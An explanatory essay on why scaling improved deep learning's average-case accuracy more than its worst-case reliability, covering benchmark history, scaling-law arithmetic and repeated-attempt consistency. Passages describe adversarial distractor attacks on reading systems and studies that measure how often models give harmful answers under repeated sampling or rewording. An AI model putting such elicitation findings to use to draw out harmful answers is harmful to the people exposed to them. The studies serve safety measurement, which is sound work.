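# Why scaling fixed average-case competence but not worst-case reliability

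## Which limits of deep learning were known in 2019, and how each has fared

Deep learning is a way of programming by example. An engineer sets up a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure gradually changes those numbers until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. The examples come from particular sources, such as web photographs, driving recordings or books. The training distribution is the mix of inputs those sources produce, including how often each kind occurs. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computation, without changing the basic method. Its best-known product is the large language model, which learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text and can then answer questions or write programs.

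A deep learning system's average-case competence is the share of inputs it handles correctly when they are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Its worst-case reliability is how well it does on its worst inputs or runs. Failures of reliability come in three kinds. A run-to-run failure is a failure at a task that the same system solves on other attempts, as when a chatbot adds up a restaurant bill correctly four times and gets the same bill wrong on the fifth. A rare-input failure happens on a natural but uncommon input that nobody chose in order to cause trouble, as when a car's camera reads thousands of road signs correctly but misreads one half covered in snow. An adversarial failure happens on an input that someone searched for because it causes failure, as when a job applicant tries out lines of hidden text in a CV until the screening software ranks the CV first.

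Between 2015 and 2019, researchers documented many things deep learning could not do. A common view is that scaling has since fixed average-case competence but not worst-case reliability. Twelve of these limits make a reasonable sample for testing that claim.

### Learning from few examples

The first of ten limits that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, listed in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) was the need for huge amounts of data. ImageNet, the standard test of image recognition at the time, supplied about 1.2 million labelled photographs for training. *Human-Level Concept Learning through Probabilistic Program Induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) compared deep learning with human learning. Participants saw a single handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to find the same character among twenty new drawings. They erred 4.5% of the time, compared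 with 13.5% for a standard deep network.

Language models changed the problem because they could use examples placed in their input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and reported tests of it using few-shot prompting. The tester writes some solved examples into the input, adds an unsolved one, and lets the model continue the text. The parameters do not change, so the model keeps nothing from the examples once the text is removed. On a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few dozen. Four years later, few-shot prompting was the usual way to test models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of a family of open-weight models (anyone can download the parameters), uses five examples as the standard setting for a broad academic exam. It also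 reports that a 70-billion-parameter model with sixteen examples in its input scored 83.0% on school arithmetic problems, against 60.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

So, at least for text, new tasks mostly no longer need their own labelled datasets, but models still need a lot of data overall. Meta trained the Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, while a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, the figure on which Warstadt and colleagues based the *BabyLM Challenge* (2023). Progress outside text has been more mixed. In a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, the median respondent expected a system by 2024 that could see one labelled image of a new object and then recognise it in real scenes. When the survey was repeated in 2022, the date moved to 2027, and Alexander still counted the milestone as unmet in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). There was more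 progress in video games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye et al., 2021) describes a system that passed the human reference score on the median game after two hours of play, though it did so through a redesigned algorithm rather than scaling.

### Common sense

The standard test of common sense was a pronoun puzzle called the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts what became of it. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The tester picks one sentence of each pair at random. Any trick that ignores the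 changed word, such as always choosing the nearer noun, gets only one sentence in each pair right, so it averages 50%. People score around 95%.

At the only Winograd Schema Challenge contest, in 2016, six systems tried sixty pronoun problems and the best got 58%. In 2018, systems built on BERT, Google's language model, did no better than always guessing the most common answer. This limit gave way during 2019, when one group reached 72.5% on the usual set of 273 sentences in May and another reached 90.1% in November.

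Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped create the test, co-wrote the paper, and they do not accept that beating the test means machines have common sense. Word association alone is enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, for example because people repair roofs but not trees. When other researchers tightened the scoring and removed leaks from the training data, accuracy dropped significantly. The objection is older than the success, though it is a little convenient to find a test inadequate once something passes it. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever techniques for this one kind of sentence without making any progress on understanding.

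The doubters can cite a puzzle that spread on social media in February 2026. It asked whether the owner of a dirty car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In a follow-up test of 53 models, five answered correctly across repeated trials.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Model Says Walk* that counting right answers to such questions is a flawed measure, because a model that recommends driving for every errand also gets this one right. They wrote two versions of each of 100 scenarios. In one version, an unstated obstacle rules out the tempting option. In the other, a small edit (a couch becomes a lamp) removes the obstacle and makes the tempting option the sensible one. Selectivity, *S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>, is the share of answers that choose the cautious option when the obstacle is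 present (*p*<sub>A</sub>) minus the share that choose it when the obstacle is gone (*p*<sub>R</sub>), and (1 + *S*)/2 converts it to an accuracy. A model that is always cautious has *S* = 0 and an accuracy of 0.5.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect *p*<sub>A</sub> of 1.00 but a *p*<sub>R</sub> of 0.18, which put it fourth of ten models with a score of 0.908. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first with 0.938, just above the human raters' 0.933. The other nine models were less selective than the raters. The remaining gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the same ratings decided which scenarios entered the test, which inflates the human score, and because stronger models have come out since.

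Li and colleagues also studied how seven open-weight models arrive at the car-wash answer, by computing the odds of "walk" against "drive" at fourteen distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is always right, so a model that based its answer on the need for the car would favour driving regardless of distance. None of the seven did. Their preference for walking weakened with distance just as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, apart from a roughly constant shift, and six of the models switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly because it leaned only weakly towards walking in the first place.

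Scores on everyday trick questions have meanwhile risen quickly. SimpleBench has over 200 such questions, on which nine people averaged 83.7%, a baseline that the research institute Epoch AI calls provisional. On SimpleBench's earlier leaderboard, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 76.4%. Claude Fable later reached 81.9%, and the third-party site Tabbit lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%.

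### Reading past a distracting sentence

By 2017, machines were close to people on SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The best system had an F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 84.7%, compared with 91.2% for people. Jia and Liang (2017) suspected that the systems were matching keywords, and tested this in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* by adding one sentence to each paragraph.

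Their procedure changes the names, numbers and adjectives in a question so that it is about something else. It then invents a false answer of the right type and combines it with the changed question to make a statement. Crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the true answer. That leaves up to five candidates, and the procedure keeps the one that makes the system do worst. One paragraph described John Elway winning Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. After the procedure added a sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, a system that had correctly named Elway named Dean instead.

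Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score fell from 75% to 36%. In the four systems Jia and Liang examined closely, 96.6% of new errors were phrases taken from the added sentence. Human scores fell from 92.6% to 79.5%, but much of that drop comes from taking the worst of several tries, which magnifies the effect of occasional slips. With one randomly chosen sentence, people lost only 3.4 points. Adversarial accuracy in this sense is still an average over questions, but each question is scored on its worst variant.

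To fix this, Jia and Liang also trained one system on altered paragraphs, which raised its score under attack from 34.8% to 70.4%. When they moved the extra sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different false answers, the score dropped to 39.2%, apparently because the system had learned to skip the last sentence.

Larger models' scores fall less on adversarial questions, but they still fall. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes results on adversarial question answering, including Jia and Liang's set, as "substantially lower" than on ordinary question answering. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4's F1 score dropped from 87.1 to 79.9 when the researchers added two plausible fake paragraphs, and from 91.1 to 77.0 when they added four.

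Some kinds of distracting text lower a model's accuracy far more than others. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions that require linking several facts. The model scored 87.3 on clean inputs, 85.0 with a random document added, and 37.4 with a passage written to resemble the question. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fell less in the same test, from 85.0 to 64.3. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) finds that the first small fraction of hard distractors causes most of the loss in long inputs, and that adding more has much less effect. Removing misleading documents therefore helps little until almost none remain.

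The harm done by merely irrelevant material depends on the task and the model. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) surrounds a four-step deduction with useless rules. Most of the open-weight models it tests held steady with 32 of these rules, and several were still perfect with 128, though one fell to 65% with 64. Small models did worse on Lee and colleagues' eleven datasets, where one random document cut the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by 22.6% and that of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 64.2%.

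### The other nine limits

Three more limits concerned reasoning. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2018) introduced SCAN, a set of simple commands, and found that a network that had seen "jump" only on its own during training could not carry out "jump twice". In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, Saxton and colleagues (2019) reported that their best network correctly answered fourteen of forty questions from British school exams. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet introduced ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples, and judged it beyond every existing method.

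Other limits concerned inputs that differ from the training examples, by design or by accident. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) showed that a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too slight for a person to notice. By the time of the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), such attacks had become a research field of their own. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave and colleagues, 2019) trained opponents that beat skilled simulated athletes by flailing in strange postures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht and colleagues, 2019) collected new test photographs by the original procedure and found that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

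The remaining limits involved the physical world and time. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, found that imitating 30 million examples of human driving was not enough to handle complex traffic. This is the long-tail problem, in which situations are each rare but together common. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) reports success on about one in five of the hardest scrambles. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, addressed the tendency of networks to lose old skills while learning new ones.

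### Where the twelve stand in December 2026

In the table, "fallen" means that the best system matches people or scores almost perfectly, either on the test that documented the limit or on a harder test of the same ability. "Partly fallen" means that systems have improved a lot, but the best ones still do worse than people or the failure returns when conditions change. "Standing" means that the original kind of failure is still easy to produce.

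*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler) let general-purpose language models steer a real Toyota around a course of cones, with a human supervisor ready to brake.

| Limit | Documented by | Status | A later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for large labelled datasets | Marcus; Lake and colleagues | Partly fallen | 83.0% on school arithmetic from sixteen examples (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) |
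| Common sense | Levesque | Fallen, disputed | Best model 0.938, human raters 0.933 (Li and colleagues) |
| Reading with distracting text | Jia and Liang | Partly fallen | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 87.3 clean, 37.4 with misleading passages (Lee and colleagues) |
| Combining known parts in new ways | Lake and Baroni | Fallen, disputed | 99% on SCAN from fourteen examples, 2022 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Saxton and colleagues | Fallen | gpt-oss-120b: 93.0% on AIME 2025, a US school competition (Lee and colleagues) |
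| Abstraction from few examples | Chollet | Fallen | OpenAI's o3: 87.5% on the original kind of ARC puzzle, December 2024 |
| Adversarial images | Goodfellow and colleagues | Standing | About 74% of small images still classified correctly under attack, 2024 |
| Exploitable game-playing agents | Gleave and colleagues | Standing | New attacks on Go programs beat all three defences in a 2024 test |
| Shifted images | Recht and colleagues | Partly fallen | 82.5% on objects in unusual poses and settings, 2022 |
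| Long tail of driving | Bansal and colleagues | Partly fallen, disputed | GPT-6 Astra: 49% of a cone course at the first attempt, all of it at the second (Ramabadran and colleagues) |
| Robot manipulation | OpenAI | Partly fallen | Winning score of 26% on fifty simulated household tasks, 2025 |
| Learning without forgetting | Kirkpatrick and colleagues | Standing | Further training cut a small model's average from 35.7 to 21.2 (Lee and colleagues) |

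Several of these marks are open to argument. "Fallen" is based only on the best system, and most of the models that Li and colleagues tested on common sense fell short of the raters. The SCAN figure comes from *Least-to-Most Prompting* (Zhou and colleagues, 2022), whose prompts led the model to break each command into parts before translating it, so the prompts arguably did some of the combining. The mark for reading may instead understate what models can do. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a claim that language models trail people on very simple statements, and argues that the earlier work overestimated the people and underestimated the models.

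The driving row is the shakiest. A cone course contains no rare events at all, and the second attempt took place in the same chat as the first, so the model could draw on its earlier mistakes. The better reason for "partly fallen" is that the company Waymo carries paying passengers in cars with no driver. Of the standing rows, the one for images rests on Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who put people at about 90% on the same kind of attacked image. The one for games rests on Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

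### Two weak points in the claim

In the sceptical essay *AI's Reliability Gap*, Arachne gives a recent version of the claim, arguing that capability has advanced fast, while reliability is a separate property that researchers have barely begun to measure. The table lends this some support. The limits that have been overcome were all measured by scores on ordinary test questions, and two of the three that remain are failures that an attacker has to search for. But some rows fit badly, because a network that forgets an old task and a robot that drops a cup are both failing on ordinary inputs.

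"Fixed" may be too strong a word for average-case competence, because test scores can rise when the underlying ability does not. Meta's researchers estimated that 85% of HellaSwag, a common-sense test, overlapped with Llama 3's training text, and that this raised the largest model's score by about 14 points. For WinoGrande, a large test modeled on the Winograd schemas, they estimated a 6% overlap and no gain, so overlap does not always inflate scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that indirectly rewording 100 exam questions lowered six models' scores by 7.0 points on average, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models and found that common-sense scores consistently predicted performance on only a few of eight related tasks. None of these studies covers the strongest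 current models, which may well do better, but they do show that a high average on a fixed test is weaker evidence of competence than it seems.

The claim that scaling did not fix worst-case reliability may be too strong. One adversarial test from 2019, PAWS, pairs sentences that share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, such as a flight from New York to Florida and one from Florida to New York. Earlier models did badly on it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* finds no such weakness in its models, even before the later stages of training. Distracting text also seems to do less harm than it did. Adding a single sentence cut the scores of the sixteen systems Jia and Liang tested by more than half, while adding four paragraphs cut GPT-4's score by about 15%. The attacks differ, so the comparison is loose, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. The evidence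 is compatible with a weaker claim, that worst-case failures have shrunk more slowly than average error.

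## Why a low average error does not bound the worst case

One reason why worst-case failures shrink more slowly than average error lies in the quantity that training lowers. For every example, a loss function turns the model's output into a number, which is higher for worse outputs. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the expected loss, the average over the training distribution:

*L* = Σ *p*(*x*) · *ℓ*(*x*)

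The sum runs over all inputs *x*, where *p*(*x*) is how often *x* occurs and *ℓ*(*x*) is the model's loss on it. An input that occurs half as often therefore counts half as much.

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes *L* the error rate, ε. Suppose a bank's software misreads one cheque in a thousand, so ε = 0.001. Every cheque might have the same 0.1% chance of being misread. Or the software might misread every cheque from a few customers whose sevens look like ones, who write 0.1% of all cheques, and read the rest correctly. The average is the same in both cases, but the maximum, meaning the highest failure rate on any kind of input, is 0.001 in the first case and 1 in the second.

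A low average error limits the failure rate on common inputs. If a kind of input makes up a share *p* of the distribution and the model fails on it at a rate *f*, those failures add *pf* to the average error ε, so *f* can be at most ε/*p*. With ε = 0.001, the software can misread at most 1% of a style of handwriting that appears on a tenth of the cheques, and at most 10% of a style that appears on a hundredth. If a style appears on one cheque in a thousand or fewer, the software could misread every one of them. Developers can train a model to minimise the largest loss within a set of altered inputs (a min-max objective), but ordinary training does not do this.

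### The price of each tenfold cut in error

A low enough average error would therefore protect even rare inputs, so it matters how much data it takes to lower the average. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu made the first broad measurements in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). For translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, they trained networks on successively larger pieces of a dataset, each about twice the size of the last, and looked for the best model size at each step. In all four, error fell roughly as a power of the amount of data, which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Better network designs moved the line down but did not make it steeper.

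Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI extended this work to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They fitted separate formulas, now known as scaling laws, for model size, data and computation. The loss fell as a power of each, with exponents of about 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for computation. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95.

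The price of reliability follows from the formula. Suppose error falls with computation *C* as

*E* = *kC*<sup>−α</sup>

where *k* is a constant. To cut *E* to a tenth, *C*<sup>−α</sup> must fall to a tenth, so *C* must grow by a factor of 10<sup>1/α</sup>. That factor is 100 when α is 0.5 and ten billion when α is 0.1. Every further tenfold cut costs the same factor again, so going from an error of 1% to 0.01% takes 10,000 times more computation at α = 0.5 and 10<sup>20</sup> times more at α = 0.1. The same arithmetic works for data.

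Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, estimated such an exponent at 0.11 by comparing published image classifiers' error on ImageNet with the computation each network needs for one pass. The table uses this and four of the Baidu exponents to show how much more computation or data a reduction in error requires. Top-1 error counts an image as wrong if the network's best guess is wrong, and top-5 error only if all five of its best guesses are.

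| Error measure | Exponent | Increase needed for a tenfold cut | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 | 0.488 | 110 times the data | Hestness and colleagues |
| ImageNet, top-1 | 0.309 | 1,700 times the data | Hestness and colleagues |
| Speech, wrong characters | 0.299 | 2,200 times the data | Hestness and colleagues |
| Translation, wrong tokens | 0.128 | 65 million times the data | Hestness and colleagues |
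| ImageNet, across published models | 0.11 | 1.2 billion times the computation | Thompson and colleagues |

The last figure is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Thompson and colleagues' exponent corresponds to between ten million and about 80 trillion times the computation.

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) projected that reaching accuracy targets set by experts, which were 1.4 to 3.9 times better than the best existing results, would require 33 to 971 times more data. They estimated that the training would take decades to centuries on 2019 hardware. Developers have since increased training data by much more than that. The best word-prediction models at the time were trained on about a billion words, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly ten thousand times as much text.

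These figures also assume that methods do not improve. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth about as much as ten times the computation. Such progress reduces the computation needed to cut error tenfold, but at an exponent of 0.1, it would take thirty years to replace the added computation entirely.

### Why loss exponents are not task-error exponents

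Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 describes how a model's loss falls as computation grows. If the model gives probability *q* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *q*. This loss does not count mistakes, so the exponent does not imply that a tenfold cut in a chatbot's mistakes needs 10<sup>20</sup> times the computation. Much text is unpredictable in principle. After "My neighbour's name is", even the best possible model must divide its probability among many names, so its loss is above zero whichever one follows. The average loss therefore has a floor above zero, and only the part above the floor can shrink.

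Progress looks slower when a fit ignores the floor, the loss that scaling can't remove. *On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) refits six Pythia models and reports that leaving the floor out changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) subtracts the floor and follows three OLMo-2 models through training. The remaining loss falls with exponents of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.36. With an exponent of one third, cutting the remaining loss tenfold takes 1,000 times as much training.

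Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that the floor is no defense of scaling, because it makes up more of the total loss as models grow, so the total falls ever more slowly. They put the effective exponent of large models at 0.05 to 0.10, and at 0.10 halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources. The arithmetic is right, but total loss is the wrong quantity for judging reliability, because it also counts failures to guess what a model cannot know, such as a stranger's name, and those are not mistakes.

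The exponents also differ for other reasons. Loss is an average over tokens, while users care about whole answers. If each token of a 1,000-token program has an independent 0.1% chance of breaking it, the program fails 63% of the time. The choice of measure changes the exponent even for the same networks. On ImageNet, Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of 0.35 for the loss, 0.309 for top-1 error and 0.488 for top-5 error.

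Many task scores do not improve smoothly as a model's loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to fit or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a smooth curve in another's, which used a different number of answer choices per question.

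Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers score the tests. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of scoring MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Scale explained 28% of the variation in loss when they scored only the letter of the chosen answer, and 61% when they scored the letter together with the answer's text. The best accuracy hardly changed. Better scoring can therefore reveal some of the scaling curves that seemed to be missing, but forecasters still have to fit the exponent for each task separately.

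### Which gaps close as models grow

An overall scaling law is itself an average over many kinds of input, some of which may improve faster than others. Held and colleagues tested this by training 255 language models, 85 on each of three collections of text, with between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations. They then tracked the ratio between the loss on one kind of text and the loss on a baseline:

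*G*(*F*) = γ*F*<sup>Δβ</sup>

*F* is the amount of computation, γ sets the size of the initial gap, and Δβ is the baseline's exponent minus the other group's. If Δβ is negative, the group that is behind improves faster and catches up. If it is positive, the group falls further behind, even if its own loss is still dropping.

The gaps between academic subjects mostly closed with more computation. For models trained on CommonPile, a collection of openly licensed text, loss started 29% higher on humanities questions and 16% higher on social science questions than on science and engineering questions. With 100 times more computation, loss on every subject came within 5% of the loss on science and engineering. For models trained only on filtered web pages, the humanities gap narrowed less, from 21% to 12%.

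Regional varieties of English gave a different result. Compared with US English, each tenfold increase in computation narrowed the gap for Canadian English by 0.3 to 0.5%, left it about the same for Singaporean English, and widened it by 0.3 to 0.8% for Nigerian English and by 0.5 to 0.9% for Sri Lankan English. On CommonPile, the smallest models did about equally well on Nigerian and Singaporean text. The largest models did about 5% worse on Nigerian English than on US English, but only about 2% worse on Singaporean English. A test at a single model size would not have shown these different trends.

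Across ten varieties, those with more speakers online improved faster, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84. When Held and colleagues trained a model of fixed size on more tokens, all the varieties improved together and the gaps between them stayed the same, but the gaps changed when the models got larger.

These results show that scaling need not help every group equally, but they are weaker evidence about the worst case than they may seem. The models are very small by current standards, and the loss for each variety of English is an average over hundreds of texts. The fits also omit the loss that remains for any model because some text is unpredictable. If this loss is higher for Nigerian texts, their total loss would level off sooner, and the gap would appear to widen even if avoidable errors were falling at the same rate.

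### Rare failures at high volume

A rare failure also matters more when more people use the system. If a chatbot fails on one query in 10,000, a million queries a day produce about 100 failures, and a billion produce about 100,000. A developer who tests the chatbot on 1,000 random queries has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 queries without a failure.

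In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from small tests by using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer on most attempts and a harmful one occasionally. Their method therefore records the probability *p* that each test query leads to the unwanted behaviour, instead of a pass or fail.

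The quantity to forecast is *Q*(*n*), the value of *p* that only one query in *n* exceeds. It is roughly the failure probability of the worst query in a deployment of *n* queries. Jones and colleagues first convert every *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). For a wide class of distributions, the highest scores follow what statisticians call a Gumbel tail, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a score is a straight line:

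ln(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger *n*.

Suppose the worst 1% of test queries have a failure probability of at least 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the worst 0.1% at least 10<sup>−4</sup>. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the queries are ten times rarer. On a Gumbel tail, it shrinks by another third with every further factor of ten, to 2.67 and then to 1.78. The worst query in 100,000 would then fail about 1.7% of the time (10<sup>−1.78</sup>), but a test of 1,000 queries would probably contain none with a failure probability close to that.

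Jones and colleagues tested how well the method predicts when four Anthropic models will give out dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. It was too low, which is the dangerous direction, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method extrapolates from typical queries, which turned out to be a poor guide to the worst ones.

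Some forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least three and a half on average. Most of the probabilities were so small that even these errors were under two percentage points in absolute terms. The larger limitation is that the method assumes future queries will resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues also tested it only on deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, while popular chatbots answer billions of queries a day.

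The forecast needs an accurate failure probability for each query, and estimating one by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful text as a stand-in. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of any harmful answer, using importance sampling. This standard statistical technique samples from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then weights each sample to correct for the change. It matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

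Testing a model once per request can miss most of the requests it sometimes fails on. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. The figure rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Llama and Qwen therefore tied when sampled once per request but were ten points apart when sampled 10,000 times. Run-to-run failures like these are what pass^k (the chance that all *k* attempts succeed) measures.

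Wording also affected the risk of a harmful answer. For one request, an ordinary paraphrase raised Qwen2.5-7B's probability of giving one from 0.02% to 45%, so a single phrasing is a poor measure of how a model handles a request. Angell and colleagues then used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased queries to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. That test was fairly easy, because the queries were 25 rewordings each of 309 requests, and a random split puts versions of the same request on both sides. The experiments also leave out models that reason before answering and conversations with more than one turn.

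### When a falling average brings the tail down with it

As the average error ε goes to zero, the failure rate *f* on any input with a fixed frequency *p* above zero must also go to zero, even if the input is rare, because *f* can be no larger than ε/*p*.

Lowering the average error ε guarantees performance on common inputs long before it does so on rare ones. If a kind of input makes up one in a million, ε must fall to one in two million to guarantee that the model handles it at least half the time. Starting from an error of 1%, that is a 20,000-fold cut. By the formula relating error to computation, it requires 400 million times the computation if α is 0.5, and about 10<sup>43</sup> times if α is 0.1.

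The tail may improve long before the guarantee applies, because a model can use what it learned from common inputs on rare ones. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on one collection of web text and tested them on books and Wikipedia as well. Loss on the books and Wikipedia was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell along with loss on the web text. The closing gaps between academic subjects also support this. However, *Effective Frontiers* (2026) models learning as a frontier that moves gradually from frequent patterns to rare ones, so average error can fall steadily while a model still fails on everything beyond the frontier.

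A recent hypothesis would support the objection if true. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that changing the data alters only the constant in a scaling law, not the exponent. If that also held for subgroups of the data, a tenfold cut in the avoidable loss on common inputs would come with a tenfold cut on rare ones, and the ratio between the two would stay the same. The paper notes that the hypothesis still needs full verification, and the widening dialect gaps are evidence against it unless the missing floor explains them.

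The objection fails, however large the model gets, when the worst input never occurs in the training distribution or when an attacker picks it. Its frequency *p* is then either zero or unrelated to how often the model receives it, so a lower ε guarantees nothing about that input.

The other is when the input does not contain enough information to determine the right answer. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the correct output that the input removes. The ceiling is 1 for a formal proof or a fully specified program, so errors can in principle fall to zero everywhere, including in the tail. It is lower for a medical diagnosis from incomplete notes, where adding another test result can raise the ceiling but using a larger model cannot.

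## How often the best models fail at things they can do

A model can fail at a task on some runs and succeed on others, even when the input is common and contains all the information it needs. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. Pass@10 is the right measure for a programmer who can test ten candidate programs and keep one that works, but an airline whose chatbot handles the same refund request all day needs a high pass^k for a large *k*.

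If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the other attempts, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

pass^k = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

A benchmark averages success rates over many tasks, but how often a model gets the same task right several times in a row also depends on how its errors are spread across tasks. Suppose a model gets 97% of all attempts right. If every attempt at every prompt carries an independent 3% risk of failure, the model gets four attempts in a row right 89% of the time (0.97<sup>4</sup>), and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. If the errors all come from the 3% of prompts that the model never gets right, it still gets 97% of prompts right every time, however many times each is repeated.

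| Where a 3% error rate comes from | Pass@4 | Pass^4 | Pass^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 3% of the time | over 99.99% | 89% | 61% |
| 6% of prompts fail half the time | 99.6% | 94% | 94% |
| 3% of prompts always fail | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes. With an average of 97%, pass^4 cannot be below 89% or above 97%.

Users can remove most scattered errors by asking each question five times and taking the most common answer, which would then be wrong about once in 4,000 questions. This doesn't help with prompts that the model always gets wrong.

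### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

To measure such slips, Google DeepMind researchers built a benchmark of 544 prompts that most people can answer and gave it to 18 models (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must say how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. In another, it sees a neon sign and must give the colour of the third letter of each word. The prompts form 136 families of four, each based on one seed question.

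The five best models were correct on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and their family pass@4 was 100%. Their family pass^4, which measures consistent success across repeated attempts and related prompts, averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among the weakest models, family pass^4 was as low as 18.6%, although family pass@4 was above 98%.

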